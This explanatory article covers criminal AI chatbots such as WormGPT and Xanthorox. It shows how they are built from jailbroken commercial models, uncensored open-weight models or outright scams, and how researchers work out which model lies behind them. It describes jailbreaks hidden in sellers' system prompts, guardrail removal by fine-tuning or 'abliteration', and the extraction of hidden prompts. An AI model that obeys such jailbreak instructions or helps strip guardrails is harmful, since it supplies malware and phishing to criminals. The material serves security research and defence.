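# Criminal AI chatbots: custom models, jailbroken commercial services or scams

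## What is sold as a criminal chatbot, and what could be behind it?

Criminal AI chatbots are chat services advertised for illegal work, chiefly writing fraudulent emails and malicious software (malware). A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text to answer written requests. The companies behind the best-known LLMs try to make them refuse to help with crime, but sellers of criminal chatbots promise that theirs will answer anything. Since 2023, sellers have offered them on hacking forums, the messaging app Telegram and ordinary websites, under names like FraudGPT, Xanthorox and Kriminal. Buyers usually have no evidence of what they are getting beyond the seller's claims.

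### The original WormGPT

WormGPT was the first of these services to become widely known. "Last", a user of the large English-language hacking forum Hack Forums, announced in March 2023 that he was developing it and put it on sale in June. His advert, which Krebs on Security (2023) reproduced, offered an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". Sancho and Ciancaglini, researchers at the security company Trend Micro who followed the sales thread, list the other selling points: fast and stable replies, no limit on length, memory of the conversation, privacy, and support for several AI models.

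*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) puts the price of WormGPT at €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with a private setup for about €5,000. *Dark AI tools*, by the security firm Outpost24, gives a second price list, in dollars, from an account named "darkstux". Outpost24 thinks darkstux was probably the developer and "Last" only the salesman.

Last told buyers that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, a model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download. Almost every later account repeats this claim, which comes from the people selling the service. In a July 2023 forum thread shown in SOCRadar's *WormGPT* (2026), a prospective buyer asked which model it was and was told GPT-J, with extra training data that leaned towards malware. The email-security firm SlashNext got access to WormGPT that month and gave the same description in a report that survives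 as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT* (2023), but used the word "allegedly" for the training. In the only test it described, SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. It found the result unsettlingly persuasive, but that does not show which model wrote the email.

Sancho and Ciancaglini still judged WormGPT "most likely the only example" of a real custom LLM on Hack Forums, though they did not know what data had been used in any further training. The claim that it was built on GPT-J seems credible, since a small team could plausibly have used that model and it would be an odd one to boast about. The claim that it was trained on malware is less credible. When Last closed the service, he wrote that anyone could take GPT-J and get similar results, and if so, the training had not added much.

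On 8 August 2023 Brian Krebs, the journalist who runs Krebs on Security, followed Last's old nicknames to social media and named him as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said that about 200 customers had paid and that he had done only 30 to 35 percent of the work himself. He also said that the service had used GPT-J since launch, though he declined to discuss the source of its models. According to Morais, WormGPT now blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime, because he wanted people to see it as uncensored rather than criminal. Sales stopped the same day, or a day later according to Outpost24, and the seller blamed the publicity.

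### A name that anyone can use

Other sellers were using the name before the original closed. On 21 July 2023, Last warned that all sellers outside his own two forum threads were "resellers or scammers", although Outpost24 suspects that one of the rival channels belonged to his own developer. SOCRadar found that, the day after the closure, a seller was advertising a $10 program called Evil-GPT as the best replacement.

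Listings for a "WormGPT 3.0" followed in 2024. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a "WormGPT 4" that went on sale in September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for life. Its sellers would neither confirm nor deny that they had their own model. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho found another site seeking investment in a "next-generation" WormGPT. The site reported raising over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure they doubt. By mid-2026, one WormGPT site presented its product as an "Ethical Hacking AI" for security professionals, according to ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI*.

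None of these has a demonstrated link to Morais's project. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) describes "WormGPT" as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI and reports that the modern variants share no code with the original. Dave Tyson, an intelligence officer quoted in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged*, compares it to Americans calling any tissue a Kleenex. The borrowed name may well have drawn more people than the original product. In February 2026, a forum user published what he said was the customer database of one WormGPT site, with more than 19,000 users. If the data is genuine, that is nearly a hundred times the number of paying customers Morais reported, though some of the 19,000 may not have paid.

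A finding about one WormGPT is not evidence about another. Simonovich analyzed two that appeared on the same forum within four months of each other and traced each to a different company's model.

### How such a service is put together

The buyer of a chatbot sees a name, a website or Telegram bot, and a payment page. Whatever the service is called, its answers come from the backend model, which may belong to someone other than the seller.

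Suppose a buyer types a request into a Telegram bot. The seller's software first adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation. The prompt might instruct the model to call itself WormGPT and act like a villain. The software then sends the whole text to a model, which could be any model. If it belongs to a company such as OpenAI, the text goes through an API, a channel that lets other programs send requests to the company's model. The software includes an API key, a secret code that identifies the account to bill. The company's computers produce an answer, and the bot displays it under the seller's brand. The company never deals with the buyer directly, and the buyer may never learn that the company was involved.

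A seller can also run his own API. The original WormGPT had one, and a careless customer posted its address in July 2023. Outpost24 reports that the API required no key or password, so anyone with the address could use WormGPT for free. But an API is little evidence that the seller has his own model, since it may just pass requests to somebody else's.

Commercial providers use training, filters and rules, known as guardrails, that are meant to make their models refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer anyway. Users can type one in themselves, and people on criminal forums swap them. A seller can also put a jailbreak in the system prompt, so the customer never sees it and needs no skill to benefit from it. A wrapper is a service that puts its own interface and system prompt on somebody else's model.

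Some developers publish open-weight models instead of offering access only through an API. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers set by training), run it on their own machine and alter it. GPT-J and many of Meta's Llama models are open-weight. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This can add knowledge of a subject or remove guardrails. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, describes how people strip unwanted material from a set of training examples and fine-tune a base model on the rest. ThreatDown describes another technique, "abliteration", which removes a model's tendency to refuse without retraining it. Both methods produce an uncensored model, one that rarely refuses. Some models are uncensored because nobody gave them guardrails in the first place.

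Writers on the subject often say "model" when they mean "service", which causes confusion. Unit 42 presents KawaiiGPT, a free program that appeared in 2025, as a purpose-built malicious model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho found that it was a wrapper around commercial models.

### Five possibilities

Investigators differ somewhat on how these chatbots are usually made. CyberScoop describes the typical WormGPT as a combination of open-source models and other tools. ThreatDown attributes most of the market to wrappers, resellers and sellers who take the money and disappear, and calls custom-trained models extremely rare. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of the market in 2023, found two main techniques, jailbroken commercial APIs and uncensored models. Together, these accounts suggest five things a buyer might be paying for.

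The most ambitious possibility is a model trained for crime. Training a competitive LLM from scratch takes enormous computing power, data and expertise, and Ciancaglini and Sancho see no reason for criminals to attempt it when they can exploit what legitimate companies have already built. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less, but it still requires suitable examples, rented processors and time. They estimated that customising a single model would take months, even with a dedicated team, which was one reason they did not believe a Telegram seller who brought out FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT within about a week. A seller who does run such a model on his own rented servers controls everything about it, including any record of what his customers ask. No AI company can withdraw it. The firm that rents him the servers, whoever handles his payments, or the police could stop him,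 though a newspaper-style profile seems to have been enough to stop WormGPT.

A seller could host an uncensored open-weight model that somebody else has trained. The model is free, so the main expense is the machine that runs it. The seller controls the system prompt and the logs, and can switch to another model at any time. The model's publisher cannot withdraw a copy that has already been downloaded, though a hosting company can close the seller's account. Customers can download the same model themselves, so the seller is charging for convenience. ThreatDown contrasts GhostGPT, which costs $50 a week, with free models that run offline, where no provider logs the requests. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin (2025) found forum users sharing scripts for building cheap alternatives to the paid services.

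A seller who builds a wrapper around a jailbroken commercial model needs no powerful hardware or training data. He writes or copies a jailbreak and pays the provider for each request, unless he uses a stolen API key. He controls only the interface, the system prompt and the price. The provider can change its model so that the jailbreak stops working, or it can revoke the key. Ciancaglini and Sancho call revocation a kill switch for malware that sends requests to commercial models. It would also disable a chatbot that depends on one key until the seller found another.

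In plain resale, the seller charges for access to another company's model without jailbreaking it, either by passing on the buyer's requests or by handing over an account login. The buyer gets the ordinary product, including its guardrails, without using his own name or bank card. Rapid7 found stolen AI accounts for sale on a crime forum. The reseller pays for a subscription or a stolen password and controls only the access. The provider can suspend the account, and if it is stolen, the rightful owner can also lock the reseller out.

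Some sellers have no model at all. They run a sales page and a cryptocurrency wallet and spend almost nothing. There is no service to switch off, only a page or channel to take down. Hackread's *Malicious AI Models Are Behind a New Wave of Cybercrime, Cisco Talos* reports that Talos caught the alleged developer of FraudGPT taking cryptocurrency for a product that did not exist, and Lin and colleagues paid a WormGPT site that never gave them access. Buyers use the word "scam" more loosely. One review in ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* dismisses WormGPT as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT", but that buyer did receive a working chatbot. Passing off a wrapper as a custom model is dishonest, but it differs from selling a product that does not exist.

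Real services can combine these types. KawaiiGPT has used models from three companies (DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi-K2). In 2023, Sancho and Ciancaglini's best guess was that FraudGPT and the other products on the same Telegram channel used a jailbreak running on stolen accounts, which would combine a wrapper with stolen access. They later described Xanthorox as a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, which would make it a customised model that Google could still cut off. A forum user who said he had tried Evil-GPT reported that it worked only with an OpenAI key. If buyers had to supply their own, the seller had no running costs and OpenAI could suspend the customer's account. A seller can also change the backend model from one month to the next, so a test result may stop being accurate before the subscription ends.

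### Where the ability comes from, and whether there is any

Calling a chatbot a wrapper explains where its ability comes from, but not how good it is. According to its developer, the original WormGPT was a model adapted for crime, but that model was two years old and had six billion parameters, at a time when the largest had hundreds of billions. A wrapper around a leading commercial model may well write better code, even if the seller falsely calls it a custom criminal AI. Ciancaglini and Sancho thought that, at the end of 2025, none of the uncensored models that people could download and run themselves was as powerful as Xanthorox, which was based on Gemini. They had written earlier that even Evil-GPT might have been a bargain at $10 if it came with working jailbreaks, a connection that hid the user's location and a key that could not be traced to the user.

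A service can also work well without changing what its buyer can do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for what a tool lets someone do beyond what their other available means allow. In 2023, a fraudster could already use ChatGPT, which would polish an email for anyone, and jailbreaks that circulated free on the same forums. Morais himself told Krebs that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference" from jailbroken ChatGPT. He had a motive to talk the product up in June, but by the time he said this he was trying to shed its criminal image and had a motive to play it down.

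## How do researchers find out which model is answering, and what did the first large study find?

A seller describes his chatbot according to what he wants people to believe, as Morais's changing account of WormGPT shows. Investigators therefore look for evidence that the seller does not control. From strongest to weakest, they can use the AI provider's account records, the service's source code, its network traffic, its system prompt, a statistical analysis of its answers, and the chatbot's reply when someone asks what it is.

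### Records, code and network traffic

A company that sells access to its model through an API receives every request in full, including the system prompt, and knows which model handled it and which account paid. If an investigator types an unusual sentence into a criminal chatbot and the company finds that sentence in its logs a moment later, the match is almost conclusive evidence that the chatbot uses the company's model. But outsiders cannot search those logs, and the company decides what to publish. Finding nothing does not rule out the company's model, because the requests may have arrived through an intermediary with thousands of other customers. A seller who runs his own model leaves no trace with any AI provider.

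Source code is nearly as good when investigators can get it. Lin and colleagues received two services, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT, as programs rather than websites, so they could read in the code which OpenAI model each one called. But most sellers don't share their code, and the code shows only which model a program requests, not which one answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched public code for programs that requested an official model by name but sent the request to an unofficial reseller's address. They found 17 such resellers, used in 187 academic papers. If a reseller swaps the model, the name in the code will be wrong, and the programmer may never notice. The same could happen to a criminal who builds a chatbot on cheap resold access, so even an honest seller could be wrong about which model his chatbot uses.

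Investigators can also inspect the data that passes between their browser and the chatbot's website. In the traffic of a service called EscapeGPT, Lin and colleagues saw a label naming the model as "gpt-3.5-turbo" and another indicating a jailbreak. Few customers look at such labels, so a seller has little reason to fake them. But the seller writes the labels, and they may be out of date. Investigators also can't see where the request goes after it reaches the seller's server. Lin and colleagues rightly treated the labels as a clue and looked for more evidence.

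### Recovered system prompts

Researchers can often get a chatbot to repeat its prompt, the hidden instructions at the start of the conversation. Lin and colleagues tried this on 55 public chatbots with hidden prompts and recovered 54 of the prompts. They checked the technique on 143 chatbots whose prompts were visible, and it worked on 93 percent. On a scale where 1 means identical, the recovered text scored 0.88 for wording and 0.83 for meaning.

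Researchers usually can't compare a prompt recovered from a criminal service with the original prompt, and a model can invent instructions it never received. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by recovering each prompt in several different ways and measuring how well the versions agreed. In one case, they also compared the result with instructions that somebody had extracted from the software itself, and the two matched closely (0.94). Agreement between versions is evidence that a prompt is real, but not proof, since a model may invent the same thing twice.

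A recovered jailbreak is good evidence that the seller's service runs on a model with guardrails, because an uncensored model would not need one. It is much weaker evidence of which model the service uses, because jailbreaks circulate freely and a seller can use one that mentions ChatGPT with any model.

### Asking the chatbot what it is

The easiest but least reliable test is to ask the chatbot which model it is. A system prompt can tell the model to call itself WormGPT, and many models get their own name wrong without any such instruction. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) asked a range of models what they were, and only a minority gave their correct name or origin. Several open-weight models from other developers, including SOLAR and OpenChat, answered that they came from OpenAI. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to training on text generated by OpenAI's models.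 A criminal chatbot that says it is ChatGPT may therefore be a free model that learned the name from ChatGPT's output.

In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models were confused about their identity. They compared each confused model's answers with those of the model it claimed to be and concluded that the claims were mistakes, not signs of copying. Zheng and colleagues later found nearly the same rate, with 11 of 41 commercial models naming the wrong developer.

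Some newer models identify themselves more accurately. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) gave the right family name, such as Claude or Gemini, in all but six of 320 trials, though never the exact model. But to get past a "WormGPT" persona, an investigator usually has to ask indirectly, through a story or a puzzle, and indirect questions cause errors of their own. Krishna and Jain (2026) put such questions to 16 models in *STEMMA*. MiniMax-M2.5 claimed a false identity in 82 percent of conversations, while GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did. A model name revealed this way is therefore worth following up, but the investigator can't tell how reliable it is without already knowing which model gave it.

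### Identifying a model by its answers

Researchers can identify a language model by the answers it tends to repeat. Models often answer "lavender" when asked to name a smell, but one that answers "petrichor" tends to do so again. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked 94 models 96 questions of this kind, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify an unknown model, he asks it some of the same questions and works out which of the 94 is most likely to give those replies.

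The method estimates the probability that each model would give each observed answer, multiplies these probabilities over all the questions and picks the model with the highest result. Parikh adds a small constant (0.1) to each answer's count, so that one unexpected answer cannot rule a model out, and adjusts the total to match. Suppose one model said "petrichor" six times out of eight and another never did, and the question drew nine different answers across all the models. The first model then has a probability of about 0.68 of saying "petrichor" and the second about 0.01, so that answer makes the first model about 60 times more likely than the second.

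With one answer to each of 40 questions, it picked the right model 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for guessing. Pasquini and colleagues needed only eight carefully chosen questions to distinguish 42 models with more than 95 percent accuracy. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) covers 165 models and uses answers of a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. Collecting the data cost less than $35. When the method has to decide whether two sets of answers come from the same model, it can be set so that false matches and missed matches have the same rate, 7.3 percent.

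These figures come from ordinary models behaving normally, and a criminal chatbot is harder to identify. Parikh tested 14 models with a one-line system prompt that gave them the persona of a friendly assistant called Ava. With each of 31 questions asked twice, the prompt lowered accuracy from 98 to 86 percent. Asking each question four times brought accuracy back up to 91 percent, but a page of instructions to be evil might lower it more than the Ava prompt did. Pasquini and colleagues trained their system on models with many different system prompts, which should help. However, the system also relies partly on how each model words its refusals, and a jailbreak is meant to stop the model refusing.

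Any method that chooses from a fixed list will name the closest model on it, even if the true one is missing. Parikh has not tested whether his method can recognise a model it has never seen. Pasquini and colleagues have a second version of their method that stores a signature for each model and could potentially report that nothing matches.

A fine-tuned model is neither quite the original nor entirely new. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) says that tracing a model's ancestry from its answers alone is still difficult and much less reliable than examining its parameters. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) make small changes to a question and check whether two models' answers shift in the same way. This worked better than earlier methods of its type, but similar answers do not prove that one model descends from another. Parikh found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells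 as its own, answered more like Alibaba's Qwen3 235B than like any other model on his list, but he did not conclude that one came from the other.

An investigator who already suspects a particular open-weight model can download it and compare its responses with the chatbot's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, used this approach to detect both harmful fine-tuning and added jailbreak prompts. The test needs a genuine local copy of the model, so investigators cannot use it this way for a closed model like GPT or Gemini.

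### Sellers who substitute one model for another

Most of these methods were developed to catch a more ordinary kind of cheating, in which a seller advertises one model and supplies another. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 offers from three of the unofficial resellers they had found, and 11 (46 percent) failed the identity check. In trials on endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the check wrongly flagged an endpoint running the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed a substitution 5 percent of the time. At a 3 percent error rate, false alarms would account for only about one of the 11 failures.

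In seven of the 11 failures, the fingerprint pointed to another model from the same developer, and not always a cheaper one. An endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini, for example, matched the larger GPT-4o. The other four matched a different company's model. Two of those were sold as GPT-5 but matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which is hard to believe of a model with nine billion parameters, so the resellers may well have been using a model that was not on the list.

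Correctly identifying the model behind a service, including a criminal chatbot, does not show how well the service works. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check, but they scored about 37 percent on a medical exam where Google's own API scored 84 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model could reason, to save money.

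Parikh found far less substitution among the hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many companies and says where it sends them. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the other four was probably the right model with its reasoning switched off, and two remained unexplained. At the last, the host was clearly selling Google's Gemma 4 as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

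Parikh established this with three independent kinds of evidence. The fingerprint pointed to Gemma and ranked Llama 4 Maverick 91st out of 94. The model gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three tries. The bills were decisive, because providers charge by the token and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. For three test messages, the bill showed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, exactly as for Gemma 4, where Llama 4 Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. The host replied that it was serving the real Llama and did not address the counts. OpenRouter then found Parikh's requests in its own records and reproduced the numbers. Within a week the endpoint had disappeared from the marketplace. Customers of criminal chatbots seldom get itemised bills, so this kind of check is usually impossible for them.

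*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) also describes how dishonest sellers can make themselves harder to catch, either by recognising test questions and sending them to the genuine model or by mixing answers from two models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a newer method that estimates what share of requests goes to a different model. Another, *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), could detect a substitution affecting 10 percent of requests after a few hundred questions, without wrongly flagging any of 26 honest endpoints.

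### How the Malla study collected its services

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington conducted the first systematic study of criminal chatbots, which they call "Mallas", short for malicious LLM applications. They collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, to 12 October 2023. They used GPT-4 to filter the listings and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings advertised criminal chatbots, and these came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

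The study is usually cited for finding 212 Mallas, but 198 of them were public chatbots rather than underground products. They were on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can publish a chatbot by choosing a model and writing a prompt for it. The researchers searched for suspicious chatbots and kept those that produced at least one usable piece of malicious code, phishing email (one that tricks people into giving away passwords or money) or fake website in three attempts. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots without a malicious purpose.

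The 14 commercial services were harder to obtain. The team got nine, two as free trial copies and seven by paying. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when they asked how well it worked, and refused to deal with them. Sites selling WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised to email access as soon as a cryptocurrency payment arrived. The researchers paid all three and received nothing. The study's tests therefore don't include the best-known services on the market.

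The WormGPT site that took their money was advertising a "v4", so it was probably not run by Morais. Lin and colleagues estimated WormGPT's income by tracing $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Morais had stopped selling around 8 August, so some or all of that money may also have gone to an imitator.

The total also looks too high. The study values 0.241 bitcoin at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, but bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 in those weeks. At the prices of the time, the bitcoin and ether it lists would have been worth about $10,000 to $12,000 combined. Lin and colleagues say they checked that the payments matched the advertised prices, so the payments may be genuine sales even if the total is wrong.

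### Which models the services used

Seven of the nine services could be linked to a particular model. The other two, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were built on jailbreak prompts and cost 10 units of Hack Forums' own currency.

| Service | Price | Backend model | Main evidence | Answers with code that compiled | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Traffic labels, classifier | 67% | Site gone |
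| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Its own statement, classifier | 65% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | Source code | 57% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | Source code | 52% | Ended when OpenAI retired the model |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum units | Not reported | – | 29% | Available |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | 22% | Site gone |
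| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Download link, classifier | 21% | Available |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum units | Not reported | – | 11% | Available |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | 5% | Available |

Six of the seven identified services used OpenAI models. The seventh, FreedomGPT, used a modified version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. Commercial models were even more common among the public chatbots, of which 174 used GPT-3.5, six used GPT-4 and 16 used Anthropic's Claude. Only two used an open-weight model, Pygmalion-13B. The evidence for the public chatbots is strong because Poe and FlowGPT state which model each one runs on.

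For three services (DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT), the researchers had only clues to the underlying model, so they trained a classifier to recognise models by their style. The six candidates were three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002) and three open-weight models (GPT-J, Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored). The researchers gave each model 20 requests for malicious code, six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. Software converted the text and code in each answer into numbers, and a neural network learned which patterns went with which model. In testing, the classifier's precision (the share of answers attributed to a model that came from that model) and recall (the share of a model's answers that the classifier recognised) were both 0.87.

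The classifier matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to the modified Llama. But it could only choose among six candidate models. If EscapeGPT had been running on GPT-4 or Claude, the classifier would still have chosen one of the six, and the result would not have revealed the mistake. The score of 0.87 does not account for such errors, because every test answer came from one of the six candidates. The score also comes from models running without a seller's prompt.

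The classifier's results are credible because they agree with the other clues; the classifier alone would not be convincing. The name Davinci-003 appeared on DarkGPT's chat page, GPT-3.5 appeared in EscapeGPT's traffic, and FreedomGPT's public code linked to the Llama model. DarkGPT also stopped working after OpenAI retired Davinci-003, as expected if the identification was right.

### What the study means by "uncensored"

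Lin and colleagues count Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 as uncensored models, along with free ones that anyone can download. The Davinci models were older commercial models that people could use only through OpenAI's API, and they would write malicious code without a jailbreak.

Three of the four services that the study describes as running on uncensored models used OpenAI's models. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed the customer's words to OpenAI without adding a prompt, and WolfGPT charged $150 for this. One of the seven commercial services used an open-weight model.

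The services' jailbreaks were not very original. EscapeGPT's prompt resembled one already on a public website. The researchers also gathered 744 public jailbreaks, found 96 that still worked on GPT-3.5, and compared the malicious code these produced with code from five of the services. On average, each service's code was more like the public jailbreaks' code than like the other services' code. One sample from MakerGPT had a similarity score of 0.84, where 1 means identical.

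The researchers made the same comparison with examples from sellers' adverts. Only WormGPT was closer to other services (0.170) than to the jailbreaks (0.162). That would fit a different backend model, but the gap is tiny and the seller chose the examples.

### How well the services worked

The researchers gave each service 31 requests taken from sellers' adverts, three times each. The share of answers containing malicious code that compiled ranged from 5 percent for XXXGPT to 67 percent for EscapeGPT, even though both used GPT-3.5. Much of the difference arose because XXXGPT produced code in the requested format in only 14 percent of its answers, perhaps because its jailbreak often failed. Price did not indicate quality, as BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10 once.

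Code that compiles may still do nothing useful. For Python, the compile check mainly catches syntax errors. Two security professionals examined 30 programs that had compiled and were not flagged by VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Four were harmless, and the other 26 were built for attacks such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies.

In a more demanding test, the team asked the services for exploits, programs that take advantage of a specific security flaw. It chose two known flaws in VICIdial, a call-centre system, and installed a vulnerable version. The nine services wrote 50 exploits, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Only five attempted the right type of attack, while many just printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

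The test was fairly hard because the flaws dated from 2022, OpenAI's models of that generation were trained mostly on earlier text, and the request contained little more than a link. The researchers tried 39 of the services' exploits on deliberately insecure practice software, and seven worked. So the services could produce standard attacks but could not adapt them to a real target.

Phishing emails needed less technical skill, and most services could write them. WolfGPT did best, with two-thirds of its emails both easy to read and able to pass a spam filter, partly because they were short. To test whether the chatbots' emails and websites would fool people, the researchers showed 83 adults in the United States nine emails and nine websites each. Participants recognised 78 percent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 percent of ordinary phishing emails written before GPT-3.5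 existed. For websites, the figures were 73 and 58 percent. Participants were generally suspicious, and called more than a third of the genuine emails phishing too.

The chatbots' emails were therefore easier to spot, but this may have been because of their approach rather than poor writing. About three-quarters urgently demanded account details or money, a tactic people have learned to distrust. Only 30 percent of the ordinary phishing emails did this, and most of the others tried to start a conversation. The chatbots' emails came from five requests, all taken from adverts, so a criminal using more inventive requests might have got better results. The researchers also removed sender addresses and links, which often help people recognise phishing in real life.

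Lin and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the services in actual attacks and found none. VirusTotal had no earlier record of the malicious code, and none of the 71 real phishing emails or 36,343 phishing pages they checked was similar enough to count as a match. This is only weak evidence that the services weren't used in attacks, because VirusTotal identifies files by a hash that changes if a single character does, and chatbots rarely produce the same output twice.

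By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still available. The BadGPT and EscapeGPT websites were gone, and WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT had ended because OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 for all customers on 4 January 2024. Reporting the chatbots directly had less effect. Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT about the public ones in autumn 2023, but 87 of the 125 on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still online the following March.

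## How does a service resell a jailbroken commercial model?

Most of the services that Lin and colleagues could identify in 2023 passed their customers' requests to OpenAI. Later sellers have used models from xAI, Google and other companies in much the same way.

### One request, from the buyer's screen and back

The seller's server sits between the buyer and the provider's API and adds a system prompt. When a request arrives, the server first checks that the customer has credit left. The language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the server must resend the jailbreak and all earlier messages in the conversation with each new message. If the request needs current information, the server can also query a search company and include the results.

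The provider charges the seller for every token the model reads or writes, so a long conversation costs more with each message. When the answer comes back, the seller's server deducts from the customer's credit and passes the answer on.

The jailbreak exploits the system prompt. Providers train their models to give weight to this prompt so that legitimate businesses can control their chatbots. A bank, for example, can restrict its chatbot to banking. A criminal seller uses the prompt to tell the model that its usual rules don't apply and that it should play a character who never refuses a request.

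The jailbreak leaves the model and its guardrails unchanged. The guardrails may still cause a refusal, so the seller has to rewrite the jailbreak when it stops working.

### Two WormGPTs, one on Grok and one on Mixtral

Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, got access to two Telegram chatbots that used the name WormGPT. An account called xzin0vich had announced the first on the hacking forum BreachForums on 26 October 2024, and the chatbot's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. An account called keanu announced the second on 25 February 2025. Both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a password-stealing script when he asked.

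Keanu had tried to stop his chatbot from revealing its instructions. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, Simonovich used his own jailbreak to get around this and see the first 200 tokens the model had processed. The output named Grok, xAI's model. A few days later he recovered the system prompt, and a few days after that a different one, so keanu was evidently still working on the chatbot. Simonovich concluded that keanu was sending requests to Grok's API with a jailbreak in the system prompt.

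The identification depends on the chatbot's own output, since Simonovich reports no source code or network traffic. It is still fairly credible, because Keanu had little reason to plant a false name and then instruct the chatbot to hide it, and Krishna and Jain later found that a newer Grok model almost never misidentified itself.

The system prompt of xzin0vich's chatbot told it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, contains several parallel networks, called experts, and uses two of them for each token. When Simonovich pressed the chatbot for technical details, it said that it used two experts per token and gave another figure that also matches Mixtral's published design. He says he has "high confidence" that the chatbot runs on Mixtral.

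The technical details are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model cannot inspect its own design and can only reproduce information from its training data or prompt. Any model trained on text about Mixtral could give the same figures once its prompt mentioned the name. The prompt is better evidence, because a seller would be unlikely to mention Mixtral in hidden instructions unless they were using it, had used it earlier or had copied the prompt from someone who did. The underlying model is most likely Mixtral, but all the evidence comes from one prompt and the chatbot's replies.

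This evidence doesn't show where the model was running. Xzin0vich could have paid for Mistral's own API, used another company that hosts Mixtral, or run a downloaded copy on a rented server. His customers would have seen the same Telegram bot in each case, but a hosting company's records could show which he used. Rapid7 later grouped Mixtral with Grok as a commercial model behind WormGPT wrappers, but gave no evidence about the hosting. The hosting matters because xAI could look for keanu's prompt and revoke his key, whereas Mistral would never see requests to a downloaded copy.

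Simonovich also thought that xzin0vich had probably fine-tuned the model on criminal material, but he gave no direct evidence for this. A prompt that tells the model to avoid its standard answers suggests that it would otherwise have given them, which fits an ordinary Mixtral with a jailbreak.

### Xanthorox

The seller of Xanthorox announced it on a private Telegram channel in October 2024 and began advertising it on darknet forums in February 2025. He charged $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package with extra features. He said that earlier services such as WormGPT had jailbroken other companies' models, while Xanthorox ran custom models on its own servers and needed no API from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

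*The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo, reports that Xanthorox revealed its system prompt as soon as the researchers asked for it. They got the same text on several attempts, and sometimes without asking, while trying to change the chatbot's personality. Much of the prompt consisted of instructions to disregard guidelines and moral limits. The rest described a flirtatious female character and two tools, one for role-play and one for looking things up. The researchers wondered why anyone with control of their own model would need to jailbreak it.

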